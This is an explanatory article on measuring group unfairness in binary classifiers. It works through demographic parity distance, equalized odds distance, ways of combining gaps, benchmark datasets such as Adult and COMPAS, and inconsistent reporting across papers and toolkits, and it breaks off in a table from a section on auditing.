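# Measuring group unfairness in classifiers: demographic parity distance, equalized odds distance, and the reporting of maximum gaps

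## Classifiers, groups and the rates that are compared

Group fairness research in machine learning studies whether a classifier treats groups of people differently, for example by approving loans for men more often than for women. Researchers usually report the answer as one number. Two common choices are the demographic parity distance, which compares how often the classifier accepts members of each group, and the equalized odds distance, which compares its error rates in each group. Both are calculated from a few rates, which come from counting people in a table.

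A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as loans to approve or decline, or defendants to flag or not flag as likely to reoffend. In most classifiers, a model turns the facts on file about a person (the features) into a score, often an estimated probability between 0 and 1, and a threshold then turns the score into a decision. If $R$ is the score and $t$ the threshold, the prediction $\hat{Y}$ is 1 when $R \geq t$ and 0 otherwise. The online textbook chapter *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness* gives 0.5 as a frequent choice of threshold. Lowering it to 0.3 will typically make the same model accept more people, some rightly and some wrongly. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, allow a separate threshold for each group.

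"Accepting" someone means nothing more than predicting 1. Whether that is good news for the person depends on the task.

Checking a classifier's decisions requires the right answer for each person, called the true label, $Y$. In practice, this label can be wrong. *Group Fairness Metrics*, an online tutorial, uses made-up hiring data in which the true label is whether the company hired the applicant, so any poor hiring decisions would be recorded as right answers.

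The sensitive attribute, $S$, is the recorded characteristic, such as sex or race, that divides people into groups. Researchers mostly choose it from the characteristics protected by anti-discrimination law, but they can only use those that a dataset contains. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) compared human rights charters and US and EU law with 36 datasets from the fairness literature. None of the datasets record religion, which all of the legal texts cover. Three datasets had a variable on disability or health, but no experiment in the survey used it as a sensitive attribute.

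A classifier can produce a gap without seeing the sensitive attribute, because other features can stand in for it. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, give the example of zip code as a stand-in for race. But whoever measures the gap must know or estimate who belongs to which group.

### Training, validation and test data

A model can do very well on the cases it was trained on just by fitting their quirks, so researchers divide the data into three parts. The model learns from the training data. Researchers then use the validation data to make further choices, such as which of several models to keep and where to put the threshold. A paper should report the accuracy and the gap measured on the test data, which researchers set aside until they have made all these choices.

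Cruz and Hardt split each dataset into training (60%), validation (20%) and test (20%) parts. They trained 1,000 models per dataset on the training part. On the validation part, they picked the model that could reach the highest accuracy and chose thresholds for each group. They then measured the results on the test part. If they had chosen the thresholds on the test data, the reported gap would have been smaller than the one the classifier would produce on new people.

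Much of this involves chance, which is controlled by a number called the random seed. A random number generator started from the same seed produces the same sequence every time. Depending on the code, the seed can determine who is in the training data and who is in the test data, what weights a neural network starts from, and in what order it sees the examples. The hiring tutorial sets `random_state=0` in the line that splits the file in half, so that every reader gets the same halves. Retraining with a different seed may change the decision for some people with scores near the threshold, even though the method and the original data are the same.

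A run is one complete training, but "five runs" does not always mean the same thing in different papers. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) uses five seeds and five different train-test splits, so both the model and the people it is tested on change. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) studies methods that first transform the data and then train a classifier on the result. Its five runs repeat only the classifier training, so they capture less of the randomness.

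### The table of counts

Take 1,000 applicants in two groups. Group A has 600 applicants, of whom 300 are qualified. The classifier accepts 240 of the qualified and 60 of the others. Group B has 400 applicants, of whom 100 are qualified, and the classifier accepts 60 of the qualified and 30 of the others. "Qualified" is the positive true label. Every applicant falls into one of four cells:

| | Qualified, accepted (true positive) | Qualified, rejected (false negative) | Not qualified, accepted (false positive) | Not qualified, rejected (true negative) | Total |
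|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 240 | 60 | 60 | 240 | 600 |
| Group B | 60 | 40 | 30 | 270 | 400 |
| Both | 300 | 100 | 90 | 510 | 1,000 |

Five rates follow from these counts. They differ in which people go into the denominator, and most confusion about fairness measures starts there.

- The selection rate is the share of a group that the classifier accepts, $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=g)$ for group $g$. It ignores the true labels entirely.
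- The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive, $P(Y=1 \mid S=g)$. It ignores the classifier.
- The true positive rate is the share accepted among those whose true label is positive, $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, S=g)$.
- The false positive rate is the share accepted among those whose true label is negative, $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, S=g)$.
- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that match the true label.

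| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 300/600 = 0.50 | 90/400 = 0.225 |
| Base rate | 300/600 = 0.50 | 100/400 = 0.25 |
| True positive rate | 240/300 = 0.80 | 60/100 = 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 60/300 = 0.20 | 30/300 = 0.10 |
| Accuracy | 480/600 = 0.80 | 330/400 = 0.825 |

Over both groups the classifier gets 810 of 1,000 decisions right, an accuracy of 0.81.

The groups differ by 0.275 in selection rate, by 0.20 in true positive rate and by 0.10 in false positive rate. A qualified applicant from group B has a 40% chance of rejection, twice that of a qualified applicant from group A. Accuracy does not reveal this disparity. It is slightly higher in group B because three quarters of that group are unqualified and the classifier rejects most of them. Rejecting all 400 applicants in group B would give an accuracy of 0.75 for that group.

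The rates are also tied to each other. Everyone the classifier accepts is either qualified or not, so within any group

$$\text{selection rate} = \text{base rate} \times \text{true positive rate} + (1 - \text{base rate}) \times \text{false positive rate}.$$

For group B this gives 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.225, as expected. Two groups can therefore differ in selection rate because the classifier treats their members differently, because their base rates differ, or, as here, for both reasons.

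### The datasets that recur

Experiments on group fairness rely on a few public datasets. Simson and colleagues collected 44 for their 2025 corpus, FairGround, partly because so many papers use the same three or so. The datasets below appear most often in work on the two distances.

| Dataset | Size | Positive label | Usual sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 people | Income above $50,000 | Sex, sometimes race |
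| ACSIncome | 1,664,500 people | Income above $50,000 | Race or sex |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 1,138,289 people | Has public health insurance | Race or sex |
| ACSMobility | 620,937 people | Same address as a year ago | Race or sex |
| ACSEmployment | 3,236,107 people | Employed | Race or sex |
| ACSTravelTime | 1,466,648 people | Commute longer than 20 minutes | Race or sex |
| Heritage Health | About 51,000 patients to 218,415 records | Charlson Index above zero | Age |
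| COMPAS | 7,214 defendants | Rearrest within two years | Race, sometimes sex |

Adult comes from a 1994 survey by the US Census Bureau and contains 45,222 people after records with missing values are removed. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that used it and traced one of its oddities to the $50,000 income cutoff. In 1994, that was the 76th percentile of individual income in the US, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women, so there are very few positive labels in the groups that fairness researchers care about. A standard logistic regression gets 85% accuracy on Adult overall, 91.4% on Black people and 92.7% on women. As with group B, the model looks accurate on these groups because nearly everyone in them has the same label.

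Ding and colleagues built the five ACS tasks as a replacement, using data from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. The sizes in the table are for the whole country in 2018. Many researchers instead take a single state or another year, so readers can't tell from the task name alone which data a paper used. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) used ACSIncome data on 195,665 people in California, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Cruz and Hardt used the national data and the four largest racial groups. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) also used California data, but its sensitive attribute was marital status, which has five groups.

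Heritage Health is used even less consistently. It began as a 2011 competition to predict how many days a patient would spend in hospital over the following year, with data on roughly 150,000 patients according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). Fairness researchers mostly predict the Charlson Index instead, which estimates a patient's risk of death from the illnesses on record. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) describes over 60,000 patients and divides them at age 70. Gupta and colleagues have about 51,000 patients and nine age groups. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) has 218,415 records and divides patients at age 60. A gap between two age groups and a gap among nine are different quantities, so it would be a mistake to compare them in one table just because both are labelled "Heritage Health".

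COMPAS is a tool that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. The dataset of the same name covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The news organization ProPublica published it in 2016 with an investigation of racial bias in the scores. The positive label is rearrest, so an "accepted" defendant is one flagged as a risk, and a higher false positive rate burdens the group that has it. The usual cleaning steps leave 6,172 defendants. The file has six racial categories, but few papers keep all of them. In their 2024 survey, Simson and colleagues were able to reconstruct how 59 papers handled race, and they found eight different methods. Of these papers, 53 used only two groups, and one used the data unchanged.

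The COMPAS file also contains an error, because ProPublica's processing kept too many reoffenders in the two-year data. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects this, and the two-year recidivism rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. But the false positive and false negative rates hardly change, as expected, since each is calculated only from people with one true label and does not depend on the share of reoffenders in the file.

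The datasets remain in use despite these problems. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) runs its main experiments on Adult and COMPAS, and *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) uses both, along with smaller versions of the five ACS tasks.

### What a gap can and cannot establish

A gap between groups shows that a classifier, on a particular dataset, distributes acceptances or errors unequally. It may be the first sign that something is wrong, but the gap alone is not enough to identify the cause. If an engineer changed the example classifier to give group B the same true and false positive rates as group A, group B's selection rate would rise to 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.35, still 0.15 below group A's. The remaining gap comes from the difference in base rates. Whether it is unjust depends on how people came to be qualified and whether the label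 measures qualification at all.

Overall rates can mislead too. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for an open-source fairness toolkit, gives the example of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, when men were admitted at a higher rate than women overall. But women tended to apply to the more competitive departments, and the department-level figures showed bias against women in four of 85 departments and against men in six. Similarly, a large enough difference in selection rates can count as initial evidence of discrimination in US federal employment cases, but, according to Fairlearn, a court still needs a causal link between the statistic and the alleged discrimination.

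## Demographic parity and its distance

A classifier satisfies demographic parity when its predictions are statistically independent of the sensitive attribute. Knowing a person's group then doesn't help anyone guess the prediction, and knowing the prediction doesn't help anyone guess the group. With two possible predictions and two groups, this comes down to equal selection rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=B).$$

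Few classifiers meet this condition exactly, so researchers measure how far they miss it. The demographic parity distance is the absolute difference between the two rates:

$$\Delta_{DP} = \left| P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=A) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=B) \right|.$$

The demographic parity distance is 0 exactly when parity holds, and 1 when the classifier accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other. In the example of 1,000 applicants, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.225, so the distance is 0.275. The dependence between group and decision also shows in the makeup of the accepted applicants. Group A makes up 60% of all applicants but 77% of those accepted (300 of 390). Under parity, both shares would be 60%.

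The absolute value doesn't show which group has the higher selection rate, so a paper has to report that separately. When there are more than two groups, Fairlearn subtracts the smallest selection rate from the largest. Its function requires the true labels as an input, but they don't affect the result. A lender can therefore calculate the distance on the day it makes its decisions, years before it knows who repaid.

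### Origins and names

In an early study, *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), Toon Calders and colleagues started from training data with an unjustified dependency between an attribute and the label, and looked for an accurate model whose predictions are independent of that attribute. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues called this condition statistical parity and allowed some slack. They defined a classifier as satisfying parity "up to bias $\epsilon$" if the total variation distance between the two groups' outcomes is at most $\epsilon$. That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. In the example, which has only two outcomes, accept and reject, it is ½ × (0.275 + 0.275) = 0.275, the same as the demographic parity distance.

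Demographic parity has many other names. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists independence, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking and group fairness. The last is confusing because it also covers measures based on error rates. Fairlearn adds disparate impact, a term from discrimination law.

The names for the distance are also inconsistent, so the formula is a safer guide than the name. The FAccT tutorial *De-biasing Classifiers with Themis-ml* calls its measure of discrimination "mean difference", which makes sense because the mean of a column of zeros and ones is the share of ones. Gupta and colleagues call the gap "statistical parity", so in their paper a low parity is good. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* uses "demographic parity distance" in its definition and "disparate impact distance" in the proof that follows.

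### Difference and ratio

Some papers and laws compare selection rates by dividing them. The ratio is the lower rate over the higher one, so 1 means parity and 0 means that the classifier accepts nobody from one of the groups. In the example it is 0.225/0.50 = 0.45. If $h$ is the higher selection rate, the two measures are related by

$$\text{ratio} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_{DP}}{h}.$$

The same difference therefore gives a much lower ratio when the classifier accepts few people.

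| Higher rate | Lower rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.45 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.81 |

If two groups have selection rates of 0.02 and 0.01, the distance is only 0.01, even though members of the first group are twice as likely to be selected. This matters for competitive jobs and scholarships, where every group's selection rate is low, so the distance can't be large.

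The ratio also has a weakness, because it depends on which outcome is counted. In the third row, the ratio of acceptance rates is close to 1, but the rejection rates are 0.01 and 0.02, a ratio of 0.50. The difference is 0.01 either way. Readers can calculate either measure from the two selection rates, so it is best to report the rates themselves.

The best-known use of the ratio is the four-fifths rule in US employment law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The example's ratio of 0.45 is far below this threshold of 0.8. The last row of the table passes, despite a difference of 0.17. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC)'s *Title VII and AI* (2023) covers how the law on adverse impact may apply to hiring tools that use AI.

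The rule's legal future is uncertain. It is part of guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines' framework is inconsistent with Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The government's personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC has sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported projected dates of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for it to take effect, but the EEOC had not issued a final rule at the time of writing. According to the EEOC's summary, other agencies could keep applying the guidelines as before.

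Machine learning papers often borrow the 0.8 threshold from US employment law and call any classifier with a higher ratio fair. Fairlearn objects strongly to this. The threshold has no validity outside that law, and even within it, a ratio above 0.8 doesn't make a classifier lawful, let alone fair.

### A perfect classifier and a careless one

Suppose a new classifier makes no mistakes on the 1,000 applicants, accepting all 300 qualified people in group A and all 100 in group B. Its selection rates equal the base rates, 0.50 and 0.25, so its distance is 0.25. The original classifier made 190 mistakes, yet its distance was only slightly higher, at 0.275. Any classifier with a distance of zero must make at least 100 mistakes on these applicants, for example by accepting 100 unqualified people from group B.

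Now suppose an employer reads group A's applications carefully and accepts exactly the 300 qualified people, but tosses a coin for each applicant in group B. About 200 of the 400 applicants in group B are accepted. Both selection rates are about 0.50 and the distance is about zero, although only about 50 of those 200 are qualified and about 50 other qualified people are rejected. Fairlearn quotes a similar case from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, who point out that the people hired from group B then do worse on average, which gives the whole group a bad track record.

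Dwork and colleagues describe a deliberate version, in which a firm picks unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against it later. They also mention firms whose auditors count how many minority candidates get an interview. These firms invite enough minority candidates, but take less care to invite the strongest ones. In another example, an advertiser shows an ad to both groups equally often, but picks people likely to want the product in one group and people very unlikely to want it in the other.

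A model can satisfy parity overall and still treat subsets unequally even without an ill-intentioned advertiser. In *Fairness Through Matching*, Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025) found unfairness on subsets in models that existing methods had trained on real datasets to be fair between groups.

### Two objections and the replies to them

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, called demographic parity "seriously flawed on two counts" and proposed equalized odds instead. Their first objection is that parity doesn't ensure fairness:

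1. Parity restricts how many people a classifier accepts from each group, but not which people.
2. A classifier can therefore accept qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, and still satisfy parity.
3. Such a classifier is unfair.

They add that this can happen without anyone intending it, because the training data may contain too few members of one group for the model to distinguish those who are qualified from those who aren't.

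These steps are hard to dispute, but they show only that parity is not enough. Someone who wants parity can accept them and add other requirements, which is roughly what Dwork and colleagues did. Their main requirement is that a classifier treat similar people similarly, and they show that this is not always enough either.

In their example, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and a lender shows different ads to people with low and high credit scores. 90% of the minority have low scores, compared with 10% of the majority. If the lender replaces the low-score ad with a hostile message, it drives these people away while still treating people with similar scores alike. A parity requirement would rule this out. For such cases, they propose matching members of the minority with members of the majority who are as similar as possible overall, and basing each person's treatment on that of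 their matches. This produces parity without letting the lender deliberately pick the wrong people. Kim and colleagues also match people from the two groups, and measure the average difference in prediction between them.

The first objection is more serious when parity is a training target than when it is only measured. Training that rewards a small distance can achieve it by any means, including careless selection in one group. *Machine learning fairness notions* calls parity particularly easy to game. A small distance is therefore weaker evidence of fairness if somebody optimized for it.

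The second objection is that parity costs too much:

1. In many tasks, the true label is correlated with the group, so the base rates differ.
2. The perfect classifier, $\hat{Y} = Y$, then has unequal selection rates, and parity forbids it.
3. The perfect classifier "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome."
4. Parity therefore forbids something useful and harmless, and the loss of utility can be substantial.

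The first two steps are arithmetic, as the distance of 0.25 for a perfect classifier showed. Most replies dispute the third, and the most common objection is that the recorded labels shouldn't be trusted this much. Distrust of the labels was the original reason for demanding independence. Calders and colleagues were concerned with labels from a biased decision process, or from several sources with different standards. A follow-up, *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, gives gender and racial discrimination as examples of such bias. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) also assumes that the training data contain unlawful discrimination. If the label records whom a prejudiced manager hired, a classifier that predicts it perfectly reproduces the manager's prejudice.

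This reply is stronger for some tasks than for others. Hardt and colleagues use the example of loan default, which is an event rather than someone's opinion of the borrower, so their third step is more plausible there than in hiring.

The right distance can be above zero even when the labels are bad. Suppose the records wrongly list 50 qualified people in group B as unqualified. The group's real base rate is then 150/400 = 0.375, and a classifier that got everyone right would have a distance of 0.125. Zero would be correct only if the records had missed 100 qualified people, which would explain the entire difference in base rates. We can't tell from the table of counts how many they missed.

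Another reply is that the labels are accurate but reflect an unjust world. Dwork and colleagues mention one philosophy behind affirmative action, which holds that unequal access to resources has left some people's potential undeveloped. On this view, group B does have fewer qualified applicants today, and a perfect classifier would pass that injustice on. This is a coherent reason to want parity, but it changes the classifier's purpose from predicting who is qualified to correcting for how people came to be qualified. According to Fairlearn's documentation, the measure rests on two assumptions, bad data and an unjust world, and may reveal nothing meaningful about fairness if they don't hold.

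If some factor legitimately explains part of the gap, one compromise is to compare selection rates only among people who share it, such as applicants to the same university department. *Machine learning fairness notions* calls this conditional statistical parity and recommends it when other considerations are relevant to the decision. People can still disagree about which factors are legitimate.

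Gupta and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Srivastava, Heidari and Krause as evidence that demographic parity best captures people's perception of fairness. That is a good reason to report it, but it doesn't answer either objection.

### The same scores at different thresholds

The demographic parity distance describes decisions, and the decisions depend on the threshold. Take five people from each group, with these scores:

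- Group A: 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.20, 0.10
- Group B: 0.65, 0.60, 0.55, 0.48, 0.42

The model is sure of itself about group A and lukewarm about everyone in group B.

| Threshold | Selection rate, A | Selection rate, B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

At the usual threshold of 0.50, the model satisfies demographic parity exactly. If a bank with less money to lend raises the threshold to 0.70, it rejects everyone in group B but no additional applicants from group A. At 0.30, group B has the higher approval rate.

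Some researchers avoid thresholds by comparing the groups' average scores, but this doesn't solve the problem. Here both averages are 0.54, so that gap is also zero.

This matters mainly when a model's maker doesn't know which threshold its users will choose, or when the threshold changes with the budget. If the threshold is fixed, the distance at that threshold describes what happens to people.

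### Comparing whole score distributions

A stricter condition, strong demographic parity, requires the two groups to have the same distribution of scores, so the distance is zero at every threshold. Kim and colleagues give three measures of how far a model is from meeting this condition. In the formulas below, $F_A(t)$ is the share of group A with a score of at most $t$, and $F_B(t)$ is the corresponding share of group B.

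The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between these two curves:

$$KS = \max_t \left| F_A(t) - F_B(t) \right|.$$

This is the largest demographic parity distance that any single threshold could produce. For the ten scores it is 0.60, which occurs at thresholds above 0.65 and up to 0.70. It is the easiest of the three to interpret because it is a difference between two selection rates, but it may occur at a threshold that nobody would use.

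The total variation distance allows any set $C$ of scores to count as acceptance, even one with holes in it:

$$TV = \max_C \left| P(R \in C \mid S=A) - P(R \in C \mid S=B) \right|.$$

Total variation allows any acceptance rule, even one that accepts people with a score of 0.70 and rejects those with 0.65 and 0.75. This makes it useful as an upper limit on the demographic parity distance of any classifier built from the same information, but hard to relate to a real decision. It is also hard to estimate. The two groups in the example have no score in common, so a rule that accepts exactly group A's five scores gives a distance of 1, the maximum. Almost any small sample of finely graded scores would also give a distance of 1, even if the model treated both groups identically.

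Sorting the scores into bins first doesn't help much, because the result depends on the bins chosen. With two bins divided at 0.50, the total variation distance is 0, because each group has three people in the upper bin and two in the lower. With three equal bins, it is 1, because everyone in group B falls in the middle bin and nobody in group A does. Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, warn that this distance can in general be extremely hard to estimate directly, and that errors in the estimate carry over to the assessment of fairness.

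The Wasserstein distance measures how far one group's scores would have to move, on average, to match the other group's. With equal group sizes, it is enough to sort both lists and pair the highest with the highest, and so on down. The five pairs differ by 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.28 and 0.32, which average 0.24. For scores between 0 and 1, there is another way to write it:

$$W = \int_0^1 \left| F_A(t) - F_B(t) \right| dt.$$

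The Wasserstein distance is the demographic parity distance averaged over all thresholds, weighted equally. Unlike the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, it isn't determined by the single worst threshold. But the value of 0.24 is in units of score, so it doesn't show how many people would get a different decision. It also depends on the scale of the scores. Halving every score and the threshold leaves every decision unchanged but cuts the Wasserstein distance to 0.12.

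All three measures reveal the problem that the threshold of 0.50 concealed. But like the simple distance, they don't use the true labels. An employer who gave group B random scores, drawn from the same distribution as group A's, would get a perfect result on all three, apart from chance variation.

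## Equalized odds and its distance

The employer who reads group A's applications carefully and tosses a coin for group B passes a test of demographic parity, because parity ignores who is qualified. Equalized odds, the alternative that Hardt and colleagues proposed, compares only people with the same true label. A classifier satisfies it when the prediction and the group are independent given the true label. If we already know that an applicant is qualified, learning their group doesn't help us guess the decision, and the same goes for an applicant who isn't qualified. With two classes and two groups, the condition is

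$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=A, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=B, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y=1 \text{ and } y=0.$$

Equalized odds requires the groups to have equal true positive rates ($y=1$) and equal false positive rates ($y=0$). The careless employer violates both conditions by a wide margin, with true positive rates of 1 in group A and 0.5 in group B, and false positive rates of 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B.

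Equal opportunity is the part of equalized odds that concerns true positives. Hardt and colleagues treat $Y=1$ as the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan. They require that people who would repay have the same chance of getting the loan in either group, but they don't constrain how people who would default are treated. This weaker condition typically reduces accuracy less.

Equal opportunity depends on which label counts as positive. In COMPAS, where the positive label is rearrest, false positives harm defendants most, so applying the equal opportunity formula unchanged will measure the wrong error. Equalized odds avoids this problem because it covers both labels.

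A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates, but so does one that accepts everybody, rejects everybody or tosses a coin for each person. A small gap therefore means little unless the accuracy is reported with it. Rosa, Drummond and Harandi (2022), in *A Differentiable Distance Approximation for Fairer Image Classification*, note that random guessing is the easiest way for a model to achieve equalized odds, so they train for accuracy at the same time.

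### Turning two gaps into one number

Write $\Delta_{TPR}$ for the absolute difference between the groups' true positive rates and $\Delta_{FPR}$ for the absolute difference between their false positive rates. In the example of 1,000 applicants these are 0.20 and 0.10. The equalized odds distance is the larger one:

$$\Delta_{EO} = \max(\Delta_{TPR}, \Delta_{FPR}) = 0.20.$$

This maximum is over the two label classes, and has nothing to do with how many groups there are or how often someone retrained the model. There are other ways to combine the two gaps, and they give different numbers:

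| Combination | Example classifier | Careless employer |
|---|---|---|
| Larger gap | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Mean of the gaps | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Sum of the gaps | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Mean of signed differences (B minus A) | −0.15 | 0 |

The larger gap, the mean and the sum are zero for exactly the same classifiers, but they can rank the others differently. For example, if one classifier has gaps of 0.12 and 0.12 and another has gaps of 0.18 and 0.02, the first is fairer by the larger gap (0.12 against 0.18), but the second is fairer by the mean (0.10 against 0.12). A reader who has only the mean knows that the larger gap is between the mean and twice the mean.

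The signed version is worse because a positive and a negative difference can cancel, as they do for the careless employer, who scores a perfect 0. The average of a group's true and false positive rates is the selection rate the group would have if exactly half its members were qualified. The signed mean therefore compares the groups' selection rates at a hypothetical base rate of one half. Like demographic parity distance, it can be 0 even when the groups' error rates differ.

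It is still commonly used. The open-source toolkit AIF360 offers it as `average_odds_difference`, alongside separate functions for the larger gap and the mean of absolute gaps. The documentation for its scikit-learn version calls it "a relaxed version of equality of odds" and says that 0 indicates equality of odds, but the example of the careless employer shows that this is false. In 2024, a user complained on AIF360's *Issues* page that this description is wrong. A participant in a discussion of Fairlearn's code on GitHub was also "very surprised" that AIF360 would let the differences cancel. IBM's *Average odds difference metric* also wrongly equates a score of 0 with equal odds. IBM also documents the mean of absolute gaps, which avoids this problem because absolute gaps can't cancel.

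Fairlearn returns the larger gap by default and the mean on request. The R package yardstick also uses the larger gap. It compares sensitivity and specificity (*R/fair-equalized_odds.R*), which gives the same gaps because sensitivity is the true positive rate and specificity is one minus the false positive rate.

### Why published figures may not match

Many papers use the maximum. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) defines the "equalized odds gap" this way, and *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2020) adopts that definition. *CuTS* (Vero, Balunović and Vechev, 2024), a paper on synthetic data, uses the same formula but calls it "equalized odds distance".

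Rosa and colleagues point out that papers combine gaps in different ways, and they report both the maximum and the mean. The choice matters more when there are many label classes, as in image recognition. If a classifier has a gap of 0.20 on one of five classes and none on the others, the maximum is 0.20 and the mean is 0.04.

Zhao and colleagues use "EO" for equalized odds, but other authors use it for equal opportunity. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid this ambiguity by writing "EOD" for the equalized odds distance and "EOP" for the true positive gap alone. They study models that learn from many tables in advance and then make predictions on a new one without further training. Averaged over 120 tasks built from the ACS data, one such model, TabPFNv2.5, has an equalized odds distance of 0.145 and a true positive gap of 0.098. For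 the most strongly constrained version of their own model, the figures are 0.072 and 0.025. These are 50% and about 75% lower, so a reader who mixed up the two abbreviations would badly misjudge the improvement.

When the equalized odds distance is defined as the larger of the true positive and false positive gaps, it can't be smaller than the true positive gap. A smaller reported value must be a mistake or come from a different formula. For a classifier trained on the real Adult data, Vero and colleagues report an equalized odds distance of 0.08 and a true positive gap of 0.09, and four of the six rival methods in their tables show the same pattern. The two measures are in separate tables, but the accuracies match, so the classifiers are presumably the same. Taking the mean of the gaps instead of the maximum could produce such figures, but so could an error elsewhere.

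### The link to demographic parity

Suppose a classifier satisfies equalized odds, with true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$ in both groups. Let $b_A$ and $b_B$ be the base rates. Each group's selection rate is its base rate times $t$ plus the remainder times $f$, so the difference is

$$[b_A t + (1-b_A) f] - [b_B t + (1-b_B) f] = (t-f)(b_A - b_B).$$

With $t = 0.8$, $f = 0.2$ and base rates of 0.50 and 0.25, the gap is (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.15. This is the gap that remained when the engineer gave group B the same error rates as group A.

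The product is zero only if the base rates are equal or $t = f$. If $t = f$, the classifier accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often, so its decisions carry no information about who is qualified. So when base rates differ, no informative classifier can have both distances at zero.

However, since $t - f$ can't exceed 1 in size, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds never has a larger parity distance than the difference in base rates, which is the parity distance of a perfect classifier. Zhao and colleagues prove this. In their version of Adult, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have the positive label, so the limit is about 0.196. In COMPAS, the base rates are 40.0% for white defendants and 52.9% for Black defendants, so the limit is 0.129.

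Few real classifiers satisfy either condition exactly. If the groups have different rates $t_A, f_A$ and $t_B, f_B$, the difference in selection rates splits into

$$b_B(t_A - t_B) + (1-b_B)(f_A - f_B) + (b_A - b_B)(t_A - f_A).$$

For the original example, this gives 0.05 + 0.075 + 0.15 = 0.275. The different error rates contribute 0.125, and the different base rates contribute 0.15. This split isn't unique, because if we weight by group A's base rate instead of group B's, the error rates contribute 0.15 and the base rates 0.125.

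The formula also gives a minimum equalized odds distance for any classifier that satisfies demographic parity. When the parity distance is zero, the first two terms must cancel the third. Those two terms sum to a weighted average of the differences in true and false positive rates, so at least one of the differences must be at least as large as the third term in absolute value. If group A keeps its rates of 0.8 and 0.2, any classifier with a parity distance of zero must therefore have an equalized odds distance of at least 0.15.

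Equal error rates don't guarantee equal accuracy either, although Hardt and colleagues write that equalized odds "enforces that the accuracy is equally high in all demographics". Zhao and colleagues show that under equalized odds, the accuracy gap equals the difference in base rates times the difference between the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of qualified people whom the classifier rejects). If both groups have $t = 0.6$ and $f = 0.1$, accuracy is 0.75 in group A and 0.825 in group B. The gap is zero at $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.2$ only because the false negative rate is then also 0.2.

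### Opposite verdicts on the same models

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, show how this works in an audit. Their auditor can't look inside a model, so it queries the model on one person at a time and stops when it has enough evidence that a gap is above or below a permitted limit, here 0.05. They judged the auditor against each model's gaps calculated over the full test data.

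All the models predict income, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Robust-Base is a small neural network trained without a fairness constraint. Robust-DP has a demographic parity constraint with a tolerance of 0.02. Unstable-DP has a looser tolerance of 0.05, a simpler network and much less training.

| Data | Model | Demographic parity distance | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome, California | Robust-Base | 0.0923 | 0.0202 |
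| ACSIncome, California | Robust-DP | 0.0287 | 0.0613 |
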